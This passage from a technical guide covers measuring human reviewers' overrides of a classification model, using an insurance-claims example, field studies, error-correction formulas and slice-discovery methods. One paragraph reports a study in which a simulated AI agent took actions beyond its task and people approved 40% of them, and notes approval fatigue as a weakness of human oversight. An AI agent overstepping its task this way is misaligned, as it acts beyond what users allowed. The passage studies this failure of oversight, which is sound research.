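Two rates describe these mistakes. Reviewer sensitivity is the share of the model's real errors that reviewers override. The false override rate is the share of the model's correct outputs that they override. Suppose the insurance reviewers have a sensitivity of 70% and a false override rate of 2% on every kind of claim. Their month of 2,950 reviews then breaks down roughly like this, rounded to whole claims:

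| Kind of claim | Reviewed | Model errors | Errors overridden | Errors accepted | Correct outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,700 | 34 | 24 | 10 | 33 |
| Handwritten | 1,200 | 96 | 67 | 29 | 22 |
| New policy type | 50 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

More than half of the overrides on ordinary claims are reviewers' mistakes, because so many of the outputs they review are correct. On the new policy type, nearly every override corrects a model error. Retraining on the ordinary overrides without removing these mistakes would give the model 33 wrong answers for every 24 right ones.

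Reviewers like these can even make the results worse. If a justified override always leads to the right category and a false one to a wrong category, review raises the error rate on ordinary claims from 2% to about 2.6%. Reviewers miss errors in 0.6% of these claims and introduce new ones in 2%. On the new policy type, review cuts the error rate from 30% to about 10%. In both cases the reviewers are 35 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. Whether reviewers can recognize errors is therefore a separate question from whether their overrides improve the outcome, and the two best-known field studies each answer one of them.

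### Two field studies of overrides

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide whether to "screen in" a report of abuse or neglect (send it for investigation). In August 2016 the county gave them a model that turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be placed outside the home was high enough, the tool showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

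A software fault, discovered later, had fed wrong inputs into the live calculation, often zeros where there should have been a record, so some workers saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers recalculated the scores with the right inputs and compared the workers' decisions with both versions. Nobody could have run this as an experiment, because it would have meant deliberately misinforming workers about children at risk.

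Workers screened in 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The contrast was sharper when scores were too low. Among cases shown with scores of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators who visited the families then opened or provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had noticed a real difference between the cases. When scores were too high, workers responded clearly only in the highest range.

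The workers could evidently tell some wrong scores from right ones, but a single override was weak evidence of an error. They overrode 43% of the wrong mandatory labels and 34% of all mandatory labels, so by Bayes' rule an override multiplied the probability that the label was wrong by only about 1.26 (0.43 / 0.34). If one label in ten had been wrong, about one overridden label in eight would have been wrong.

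The bail study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), is less encouraging. It examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

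These overrides are hard to judge because a detained defendant has no chance to miss court (the selective labels problem). The researchers got around this in three steps, which rely on judges having worked rotating shifts and so received broadly similar cases.

1. For defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people that judge released. They extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100%, which estimates the misconduct rate if every such defendant went free.
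2. They repeated this for many cutoffs. The result is the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at each level of leniency.
3. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a lenient judge did not look worse merely for being lenient.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, although that estimate has a standard error of 14 points. Angelova and colleagues published a later version in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, with the same 90% figure.

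Access to independent information probably explains part of the difference between the studies. The call workers heard the call, could open the underlying records, and had done the job before there was a score. When the fault turned a record into a zero, they could still read the correct record. The bail judges usually decided from a short report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely questioned the defendant. The report included some details that the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness, but most judges seem to have used such details badly. Better and worse judges treated the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, but the worse ones reacted more to irrelevant events. After a hearing for an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for a few shifts, while the better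 judges showed no such drop.

The benchmarks also differ. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions mainly with a recalculated score from the same model. This can show that workers noticed faulty inputs, but not that they would notice a blind spot, where the model is wrong even with the right inputs. Angelova and colleagues compared overrides with what defendants went on to do, which is a harder test because reviewers can't look up whether someone will miss court. Insurance claims are closer to the hotline in this respect. The policy and the form usually settle the right category, so a reviewer who reads them has a real advantage over one who has to predict what a person will do.

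The judges' skill was fairly stable. Skill estimated from the first half of each judge's cases had a correlation of 0.64 with skill estimated from the second half, after allowing for chance. Years of experience did not predict skill. A claims team therefore has reason to measure each reviewer's skill rather than assume that the senior reviewers are right.

Reviewers may also override a model for reasons unrelated to whether it was right. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, mostly officers who prepare risk scores for judges. Some officers overrode a recommendation to release because they feared blame if the person committed another crime, or because the charge would look bad in public. One preferred to recommend detention and let the judge overrule it. Concern about blame may also affect whether reviewers accept a recommendation.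 In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with recommendations shielding judges from criticism, so judges may accept some recommendations more for that protection than because they agree.

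### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. In a review queue, this bias lowers sensitivity. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, makes people reject good advice, which raises the false override rate.

The measured effect of wrong AI advice on people's judgments varies widely between studies. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026)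 compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

Part of the variation may come from who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts working outside their usual job. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did their own kind of work. That is mildly reassuring for an insurer with trained reviewers, though the radiologists were also experts.

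The experiment closest to claims review is by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. How often people caught an error depended mostly on its type:

- They corrected 82% of errors such as swapped digits.
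- They corrected about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category in the table.
- They corrected 31% of errors that could be recognized only by understanding the rules for which figures counted.

The last result matters most for blind spots. A model tends to fail on a new kind of case because the rules for it are unfamiliar, and reviewers in this experiment mostly missed errors of that kind.

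Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong, both correct and incorrect ones, so asking reviewers for corrected outputs can leave more of the model's errors unmarked. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People with favorable views of AI missed more errors. Slower workers did somewhat better overall, but time spent was a poor guide to individual decisions, since people averaged 55 seconds both on screens they got right and on screens they got wrong.

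The same problem arises when people approve the actions of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in other software. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Thirty-four participants had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task, or 40%. The rate ranged from 21% for posting publicly that the user was traveling to 88% for calling the airport to confirm a flight. Some of these approvals seem to reflect preference more than error, since a user may be glad of a call they didn't ask for, and an approval log alone cannot show which approvals were mistakes.

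Repetition makes approvals even harder to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving rather than growing trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic have both named approval fatigue as a central weakness of asking people about every action. It also cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. A rising approval rate could therefore mean that supervision has become closer or looser, or that the agent has improved.

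### Measuring reviewers with seeded cases and blind second review

The most direct way to estimate sensitivity and the false override rate is to check reviewers' decisions on cases where the team knows the right answer. The team can add such cases, called seeded cases, to the review queue, made to look like any other. To measure sensitivity, the insurer takes settled claims, attaches a wrong category to each and counts how many the reviewers override. To measure the false override rate, it does the same with the right category. It must keep seeded claims out of the error counts and make sure that no decision on them reaches a customer.

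If reviewers override 70 of 100 seeded errors, the estimated sensitivity is 70%, give or take about 9 percentage points. The choice of errors matters more than this margin. If the insurer had planted only the equivalent of swapped digits, a sensitivity like the one Beck and colleagues found would be estimated at 82%, even though reviewers were missing most errors that depended on the rules. Seeded errors should be ones the model has made, in proportion to how often it makes them. But a team can't plant a kind of error nobody has noticed yet, so seeded cases are least informative about undiscovered blind spots.

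Blind second review helps separate the model's errors from the reviewers' errors. A second person works out the answer without seeing the model's output or the first reviewer's decision, and an expert settles any disagreement. The second review is blind because people who see the same suggestion can make the same mistake. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between annotators may overstate quality when they all started from the same machine-made labels.

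Seeding suits the ordinary claims, and a second review suits claims of the new policy type. Reviewers accepted 1,643 ordinary claims, of which about 10 were wrong, so a second reviewer would have to redo about 160 to find one missed error. Seeding would take far less work. Reviewers accepted 39 claims of the new policy type, of which about 5 were wrong. A second reviewer could redo all 39 in an afternoon and measure sensitivity on those claims directly. After six months, the reviewed claims of this type would contain about 90 model errors, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 10 points.

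An expert can estimate the false override rate by checking whether each of the 57 overrides on ordinary claims was justified. About 33 were not. Nearly all of the 1,700 claims had correct outputs, so the rate is close to 33 / 1,666, or 2%. This method takes 57 expert decisions, while measuring so small a rate equally well by seeding correct claims would take well over a thousand of them.

A second reviewer can also be wrong. Suppose 100 claims of the new policy type contain 30 errors, of which the first reviewer catches 21 and the second 24. If they miss errors independently, the first reviewer will catch about 17 of the second reviewer's 24, which correctly puts the first reviewer's sensitivity at about 70%. If both find the same errors hard, all 21 could be among the 24, and the first reviewer's sensitivity would appear to be 88%. The second reviewer should therefore have different training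 or better information, and an expert should check some of the claims on which the two agree.

Reviewers can also record their own answer before they see the model's. The team can then count how often a wrong output leads a reviewer to abandon a correct first answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, takes this measure of automation bias from an earlier review. Recording answers first roughly cancels the time the model saves, so it makes sense only for a sample of cases.

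### Correcting the override rate

Once the team has both rates, it can work back from overrides to errors. Let e be the model's true error rate on some kind of claim, s the reviewers' sensitivity and f their false override rate. Overrides come from two sources. Reviewers override a share s of the outputs that are wrong and a share f of the outputs that are right, so the override rate r is

r = e × s + (1 − e) × f

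Collecting the terms in e gives r = f + e × (s − f), and therefore

e = (r − f) / (s − f)

or, in words,

true rate = (override rate − false override rate) / (sensitivity − false override rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Applied to the claims:

| Kind of claim | Override rate | Calculation | Corrected error rate | Errors a month |
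|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.4% | (0.0335 − 0.02) / 0.68 | 2% | about 340 |
| Handwritten | 7.4% | (0.0742 − 0.02) / 0.68 | 8% | about 160 |
| New policy type | 22% | (0.22 − 0.02) / 0.68 | 29% | about 290 |

The correction lowers the rate for ordinary claims and raises the other two. Before the correction, the override rate on the new policy type was between six and seven times the rate on ordinary claims. Afterwards, the error rate is about fifteen times as high. The new policy type also goes from having far fewer total errors than ordinary claims to having nearly as many.

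An error in the false override rate mainly affects the estimate for ordinary claims, while an error in sensitivity mainly affects the estimate for the new policy type. If the false override rate were 1% instead of 2%, the estimates would be 3.4% for ordinary claims and 30% for the new policy type. If it were 3%, they would be 0.5% and 28%. If sensitivity were 60%, the estimate for the new policy type would be 34%, and if it were 80%, the estimate would be 26%. The estimate for ordinary claims would stay near 2% in both cases. A team looking for blind spots should therefore put most of its effort into measuring sensitivity.

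Dividing by 0.68 also makes the margin of error about one and a half times as wide. With 11 overrides in 50 reviews, the corrected error rate is 29%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 46%, before allowing for uncertainty in s and f. If the override rate happens to fall below f, the formula gives a negative error rate, which means the true rate can't be distinguished from zero with the available data.

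### When reviewers share the blind spot

So far the reviewers have been equally good at every kind of claim. If they know as little about the new policy as the model does, their sensitivity will be lowest exactly where the model is worst. Suppose that the true error rate on the new policy type is still 30%, but the team corrects with the overall sensitivity of 70%:

| Actual sensitivity on the new policy type | Override rate | Corrected rate, assuming 70% |
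|---|---|---|
| 70% | 22.4% | 30% |
| 31% | 10.7% | 13% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 4% |

In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 31% of the errors that required knowing the rules, which is the figure used in the middle row. At that rate, the correction finds less than half of the errors. In the bottom row, the override rate is close to the 3.4% on ordinary claims, so the blind spot is barely detectable in the data. When sensitivity equals the false override rate, s − f is zero and overrides contain no information about errors.

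More reviews of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The remedy is to estimate sensitivity separately for each kind of claim, using blind second review by someone who knows the rules for that kind. For a new product, this could be the person who wrote the policy. If the team can't do this for every kind of claim, a random audit with blind expert review might still find errors that ordinary reviewers accept. A low override rate on an unfamiliar kind of claim is suspect until somebody has checked it.

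### Estimating reviewer errors from their disagreements

If several people review the same outputs, a team can estimate how reliable each reviewer is without knowing the correct answers. The Dawid–Skene algorithm (1979) estimates how likely each output is to be wrong based on the reviewers' estimated reliability, uses those probabilities to update the reliability estimates, and repeats both steps.

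Take eight claims that three reviewers, R1, R2 and R3, have each checked independently.

| Claim | R1 | R2 | R3 | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | override | override | override | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | override | override | accept | 67% | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | override | override | accept | 67% | 88% | 98% |
| 4 | override | accept | override | 67% | 75% | 76% |
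| 5 | accept | accept | override | 33% | 8% | 2% |
| 6, 7 and 8 | accept | accept | accept | 0% | 2% | 1% |

The last three columns give the probability that the model's output was wrong. The calculation runs as follows.

1. Start with the share of reviewers who overrode each claim. Two overrides out of three give 67%. The probabilities add up to 3.33, so the algorithm begins by expecting 3.33 wrong outputs and 4.67 right ones.
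2. Estimate each reviewer's sensitivity. R1 overrode claims 1 to 4, whose probabilities add up to 3.00, so R1's sensitivity is 3.00 / 3.33 = 90%. The same calculation gives 70% for R2 and 60% for R3.
3. Estimate each reviewer's false override rate from the probabilities that the outputs were right. For claims 1 to 4 these add up to 1.00, so R1's rate is 1.00 / 4.67 = 21%. R2's is 14% and R3's is 21%.
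4. Recalculate each claim. Before considering the decisions on claim 2, the chance that its output is wrong is 3.33 / 8 = 0.417. If it is wrong, R1 and R2 caught the error and R3 missed it: 0.417 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.105. If it is right, R1 and R2 overrode it falsely and R3 was right to accept it: 0.583 × 0.214 × 0.143 × 0.786 = 0.014. The new probability is 0.105 / (0.105 + 0.014) = 88%.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers settle.

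Claims 2 and 4 each had two overrides out of three, but the algorithm now separates them. R1 and R2 both overrode the model on claim 2, while one of the overrides on claim 4 came from R3, who disagrees with the others more often. By the second round, R3's estimated sensitivity has fallen to 50% and R1's has risen to 96%.

The example also shows a problem with small datasets. If the rounds continue, the probability for claim 4 climbs toward 100%, and the algorithm ends up treating R1 as infallible, which eight claims are too few to justify. Real use needs many more reviews per person, and usually a mild starting assumption that every reviewer makes some mistakes. Seeded cases also help, because the team fixes their probabilities at 0% or 100%, which gives every round some true answers to work from.

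When there are more than two possible answers, the algorithm estimates a table for each reviewer of how often they choose each category when another is correct. The table can show, for instance, that R3 regularly files floods as water damage.

The main weakness is that step 4 multiplies the reviewers' rates, which assumes their mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of errors, all three will miss only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if all three misunderstand the new policy in the same way, they will accept the same wrong outputs, and the algorithm will assign a high probability to the model being right. Reviewers who can see the model's answer are especially likely to make the same mistakes. Dawid–Skene is therefore bad at finding errors that every reviewer makes, although it is good at identifying a careless reviewer.

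### Noise and disagreement about the rule

Every method so far assumes that each claim has a right answer, but reviewers sometimes disagree about the rule. In one pretrial agency, Riley met an officer who counted a defendant as employed at 20 hours of work a week and a colleague who required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Each applied their own definition consistently, so neither had made a careless error.

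One way to separate this from noise is to give reviewers some of the same claims again after several weeks, when they are unlikely to remember them. A careless reviewer will contradict their own earlier decisions. A reviewer with a different rule will repeat them. Suppose that two reviewers decide between two categories and each slips at random on a share q of the claims. If they follow the same rule, a reviewer agrees with their own earlier decision with probability

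(1 − q)² + q²

because both decisions must be right or both wrong. Two different reviewers agree with each other at the same rate. Now suppose that, on claims for burst pipes after storms, each reviewer repeats 95% of their own decisions but the two agree on only 60%. Random slips at that level would leave them agreeing on about 95% too, so most of the gap must come from something systematic.

When two reviewers disagree, one of them may have misunderstood something, and a conversation will often resolve it. The team shows both reviewers the claim, the relevant passage of the policy and each other's reasons. If one of them says "I missed that", that reviewer's original decision was an error. If both have read the passage and still disagree, the rule doesn't settle the case.

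Averaging is a poor way to resolve this kind of disagreement. If two of three reviewers still apply last year's definition of a flood, Dawid–Skene will treat that definition as correct and lower its estimate of the third reviewer's accuracy, even though the third may be the only one who has read the new policy. Someone with authority over the rule has to choose a definition, write it down and have the affected claims reviewed again. Until then, the team should record those claims as undecided and leave them out of the error rate, but still track how many there are, because an unclear rule can itself produce a cluster of overrides.

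## Grouping errors into slices that can be described

So far the insurance claims have come sorted into three kinds, and the team only had to measure the error rate in each. A team that starts from its own records has 157 overrides but no list of kinds. It has to work out which overrides belong together and describe each group clearly enough that someone else could tell whether a new claim belongs to it. Without such a description, nobody can collect more claims of that kind for retraining.

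### Reading overrides and sorting them by cause

The simplest method is to read the overrides. Reading all 157 would take one person about a day, at three minutes each. For each override, the reader compares the claim, the model's output and the correction, and writes a short reason for the error. The reader then groups similar reasons into categories and defines each one with an example. A second person applies the definitions to a fresh set of overrides, and the two rewrite any category they disagree on. This produces a taxonomy of errors, which is a list of defined categories with a count for each.

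de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, did this for reviews of films and products. They took reviews that several classifiers had all wrongly sorted as positive or negative, and used two pilot rounds to settle the categories. Eight people then went through 60 new errors from each of three datasets, with four people on each error. They decided whether the model or the original label was wrong and chose a reason from six options, such as sarcasm or an even mix of praise and criticism. If the text had offered enough clues to the right answer, the error went through another round with ten finer categories, such as negation and comparison.

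The causes of errors depended on the kind of review. Mixed opinions accounted for 30% of the errors on product reviews, where sarcasm hardly appeared, while sarcasm was a leading cause of errors on film reviews. A team therefore can't count on another team's taxonomy to fit its own errors.

The evaluators judged the model right and the label wrong in a third of the errors on products, and in 17% and 7% of those in the two film datasets. Errors that every classifier makes probably include more wrong labels than errors in general, but a claims team should still expect something similar. At the reviewer sensitivity and false override rate assumed earlier, about 56 of the 157 overrides are reviewers' mistakes, so the taxonomy needs a category for them.

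The evaluators reached a consensus on the reason for 81.2% of the errors, though two votes out of four counted as a consensus if the other two evaluators disagreed with each other.

A taxonomy's main weakness is that it counts errors without showing how often the model succeeds on similar cases. For example, if 30 of the 157 overrides (19%) concern claims with two causes of damage, but a third of all claims mention two causes, the model does better on those claims than on the rest. To interpret the count, the reader has to apply the same definition to a sample of accepted claims. Categories such as "unclear" are also a problem because nobody can search for more claims that fit them.

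### Searching the recorded attributes

If each record has fields such as policy type, region and form version, a program can check all of them. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) built a tool for this called Slice Finder, which takes a table of cases with their attributes and the model's loss on each case. Loss measures how wrong an output is. In the simplest version, it is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output. The tool describes each slice with one condition or several joined by "and", such as "policy type is new and region is north".

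Slice Finder compares the loss in each slice with the loss on all other cases and divides the difference by the typical spread of the losses:

effect size = √2 × (loss in slice − loss elsewhere) / √(variance in slice + variance elsewhere)

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. With the true error rates of the claims example, the new policy type has an effect size of 0.80 and handwritten claims 0.19. The search then proceeds as follows:

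1. Test every slice with a single condition.
2. Keep the slices whose effect size exceeds a chosen threshold and is unlikely to be due to chance.
3. Add a second condition to the slices that did not qualify, skipping any that lie inside a slice already found.
4. Continue with more conditions until there are as many slices as the user asked for.

In one example, a model used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Its average loss was 0.35 overall, but 0.22 for women and 0.56 for people with a doctorate.

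SliceLine, which Svetlana Sagadeeva and Matthias Boehm published in 2021, searches the same kind of table but ranks slices by a single score:

α × (slice error / average error − 1) − (1 − α) × (all cases / slice cases − 1)

The first part rewards a slice for having a high error rate, and the second penalizes it for being small. The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how much each part counts. The whole dataset always scores 0. With α = 0.95, the claims example gives:

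- **New policy type:** 0.95 × (0.30/0.04 − 1) − 0.05 × (20,000/1,000 − 1) = 6.175 − 0.95 = 5.2
- **Handwritten claims:** 0.95 × (0.08/0.04 − 1) − 0.05 × (20,000/2,000 − 1) = 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5

Ordinary claims score −0.5. The size penalty matters most for narrow slices. If 100 new-policy claims from one region had an error rate of 40%, they would score −1.4, even though their error rate is higher than that of the new policy type as a whole. A slice with a 30% error rate needs at least 161 claims to score above zero. With α = 0.5, the new policy type would score −6.3, far below ordinary claims, so a team should try several values of α before trusting the ranking.

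Slice Finder and SliceLine can rank different slices first. Suppose all claims of the new policy type arrive through an online portal, along with 1,000 ordinary claims. The portal slice contains 2,000 claims and has an error rate of 16%. Its effect size is 0.47, above the threshold of 0.4 that Chung and colleagues used in some of their tests. Slice Finder lists larger slices first when the number of conditions is equal, so it would put the portal above the new policy type. SliceLine would reverse that order, because it would give the portal a score of 2.4 and the new policy type a score of 5.2. A team that checked only Slice Finder's first result might look for a fault in the portal instead of examining the new policy type.

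To test Slice Finder, Chung and colleagues planted slices in the data by randomly flipping the labels of half the cases in them. The search described above recovered these slices better than a decision tree, which misses overlapping slices because it divides the data into separate parts. Both did better than clustering, which groups similar cases without regard to errors. On real data, the clusters had average effect sizes around zero. Similar cases don't necessarily share errors, so a method has to use the errors to form the groups.

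Like the earlier search for confident errors, an attribute search depends on what the records contain. If they omit the policy type, the search may return a stand-in such as "received after March 1", or nothing. Adding many fields quickly increases the number of possible slices. Twenty fields with five values each give 100 slices with one condition, 4,750 with two and 142,500 with three. *AutoSlicer* (2022) reduces the work by dropping slices below a minimum size and extending the candidates with the strongest statistical evidence first. But among thousands of candidates, some will still look bad by chance.

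### Searching learned representations

Sometimes the errors share a feature that no data field records, such as something in the text of a claim or the appearance of a scan. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and similar inputs tend to get similar lists. A program can treat these lists as positions in a space and look for regions with many errors.

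*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses three steps to group errors into slices that can be described. It needs the inputs, the right answers and the model's outputs, but no access to the model's internals.

The first step is to embed the inputs with a network that places images and text in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog lands near the word "dog". The second fits a mixture model, which assumes that every case belongs to one of several hidden slices. Each slice has its own region of the space, its own mix of right answers and its own mix of model outputs. The fit of a case to a slice is

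P(slice) × P(position | slice) × [P(right answer | slice) × P(model's output | slice)]^γ

As in the Dawid–Skene algorithm, the program alternates between assigning cases to slices and re-estimating the slices. If γ is 0, only similarity counts, and the result is ordinary clustering. A large γ groups cases with the same kind of error even if they look different. For the insurance company, a good slice might contain claims with similar policy wording that the model labeled "water damage" when the right category was "flood".

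The third step names the slice. The program averages the positions of the slice's members, subtracts the average for the most common category, and picks from a prepared list the phrase that best matches the result. If the right phrase is missing from the list, the program will return a wrong one.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, in 1,235 settings where they knew which slice the model did badly on. Domino identified the slice in 36% of the settings, and earlier methods did so in at most 23%. On photographs, the phrase Domino ranked first was the slice's correct name or a synonym in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

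Domino therefore missed nearly two thirds of the slices. A much simpler method, which sorted the cases into a table by right answer and model output without a mixture model, did better on slices caused by misleading correlations. A claims team should make this table first because it takes only a few minutes.

The Spotlight is a method that looks for one bad region at a time. d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, use the representation from the last hidden layer of the model under test. A spotlight has a center and a width, and each case gets a weight that falls from 1 at the center to 0 at the edge:

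weight = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

A larger τ makes the spotlight narrower. The program starts with a spotlight that covers all the data, then moves and narrows it to maximize the weighted average loss. The total weight must stay above a minimum so that the spotlight doesn't shrink to the single worst error. To find another region, the program lowers the losses of the cases it has already found and starts again.

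On Amazon product reviews, the first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English consistently classified as negative. This surprised d'Eon and colleagues. When they listed the reviews with the highest individual losses, almost all were mislabeled, for example a scathing review with a high star rating. Mislabeled examples have very large losses but aren't necessarily close together, so a search for regions is less likely to pick them up than a list of the worst errors.

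The minimum size is a matter of judgment. d'Eon and colleagues found that spotlights on 0.1% of the data were usually too small to have a recognizable theme, and those on 10% included too many correct outputs. They settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. Five percent of the 20,000 claims is 1,000, the same as the number of claims of the new policy type. But only 50 of the 2,950 reviewed claims are of that type, so a 5% spotlight on the reviewed claims would have to include about 100 others. Weighting each claim by the inverse of its inclusion probability would restore the right proportions.

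The Spotlight produces an unnamed list of cases, and someone has to recognize what they have in common. For the Amazon reviews, d'Eon and colleagues had to look for unusually frequent words. For the chest X-rays, they lacked the medical knowledge to judge whether some groups made sense. A claims team would have the same trouble if it left this step to engineers who don't know the policies.

Comparisons of the two methods need care. Eyuboglu and colleagues reported that Domino usually did better than the Spotlight. d'Eon and colleagues replied that these results didn't match their own experience, and suspected that the tests had used poor settings. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) later measured precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice that belong to the slice the researchers had in mind. The Spotlight scored between 0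 and 0.25 on their four datasets, while Domino scored between 0.41 and 0.86.

One of those datasets contains photographs of birds, with waterbirds usually shown over water and landbirds over land. d'Eon and colleagues had named it as a dataset where the Spotlight might fail. A model can learn to rely on the background instead of the bird, and its internal representation will then mostly encode backgrounds. A team that suspects its model uses such a shortcut should embed the cases with a different network.

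Recorded attributes can also be more informative than a learned representation. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extended Domino to chest X-rays with written reports and technical data. In one test, the classifier's training data contained few side views of patients with an enlarged heart. The method reached a precision at 10 of 0.91 using only the technical data, which record the view, compared with 0.62 using only the images.

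### Having a language model propose descriptions

The methods above form groups first and then look for a description of each. A language model can instead propose descriptions first, which a program then tests against the errors. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to models that find and outline objects in photographs. It needs the images, a short description of the task, and a record of where the model was right and wrong.

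1. A language model reads the task description and lists conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night".
2. A second model, which handles both images and text, describes regions in a sample of the images. The language model looks for recurring features in these descriptions and turns them into further hypotheses.
3. The second model answers yes or no to whether each object fits each hypothesis. Its raw scores for the two answers give a match between 0 and 1:

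   match = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

4. The program keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the match gets stronger. It looks only at matches above 0.5, sorts them, and fits a line to the errors in one stretch of the list after another. The steepest line must have a slope above 0.2, so that raising the match from 0.5 to 1 would raise the error rate by more than 10 percentage points.

The last step guards against plausible guesses that are wrong. It accepted hypotheses about dumpsters that look like trucks and suitcases that won't close, but rejected "very distant cars" because errors didn't rise consistently as the match got closer. However, the test uses the steepest slope from any stretch of five or more objects, so a hypothesis can pass because a few errors happen to fall together.

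For an evaluation, three researchers defined 42 types of error in more than 12,000 images, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these types. On the object detection part, GH-ESD reached a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, an earlier method that tags each object and searches combinations of the tags.

The bigger difference was the number of descriptions a person would have to read. GH-ESD produced 102 hypotheses, of which 74% were relevant to a known slice, and together they covered 90% of those slices. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations, of which 36% were relevant, and they covered 71% of the slices. A sentence can express that a person is in front of the bicycle, which tags such as "bicycle" and "partly hidden" can't. But the language model that wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses also judged their relevance, which may have favored them.

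Most of the useful hypotheses came from general knowledge. The conditions from the first step alone gave a precision of 0.62, those drawn from the images gave 0.21, and the two together gave 0.73. For the claims team, a language model would readily suggest that handwriting is hard to read, but it would have no information about the terms of a policy the company has just introduced. The team would have to supply the policy documents and a sample of overrides, and could then test a hypothesis such as "the policy covers floods separately" on both overridden and accepted claims.

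Once a slice has a description, a program can search for more cases that fit it. GH-ESD took the slice "bicycle partially occluded by a person" and searched a separate training set for matching images. Retraining with more weight on those images raised the average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining on all the bicycle images raised it only to 28.6. GH-ESD didn't test extra weight on a different group of bicycle images, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right slice.

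Konforti and colleagues object to using a separate language model to explain errors, because its explanations aren't based on how the tested model reached its answer. In one of their examples, Domino gave "man" as an explanation for errors on photographs of women.

CB-SLICE works with classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then base their output only on those concepts. It changes one predicted concept at a time to find which ones most influence the wrong outputs. It then groups the errors by their values on these concepts and names each group after the concepts that most affect which cases belong to it.

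One group contained landbirds that the classifier had labeled as waterbirds. It had wrongly predicted that they were medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were waterbirds. In other groups, the classifier predicted every concept correctly but still gave the wrong output, usually because it had rarely seen that combination of concepts. A team would look for examples that teach the concept in the first case, and for more examples of the combination in the second.

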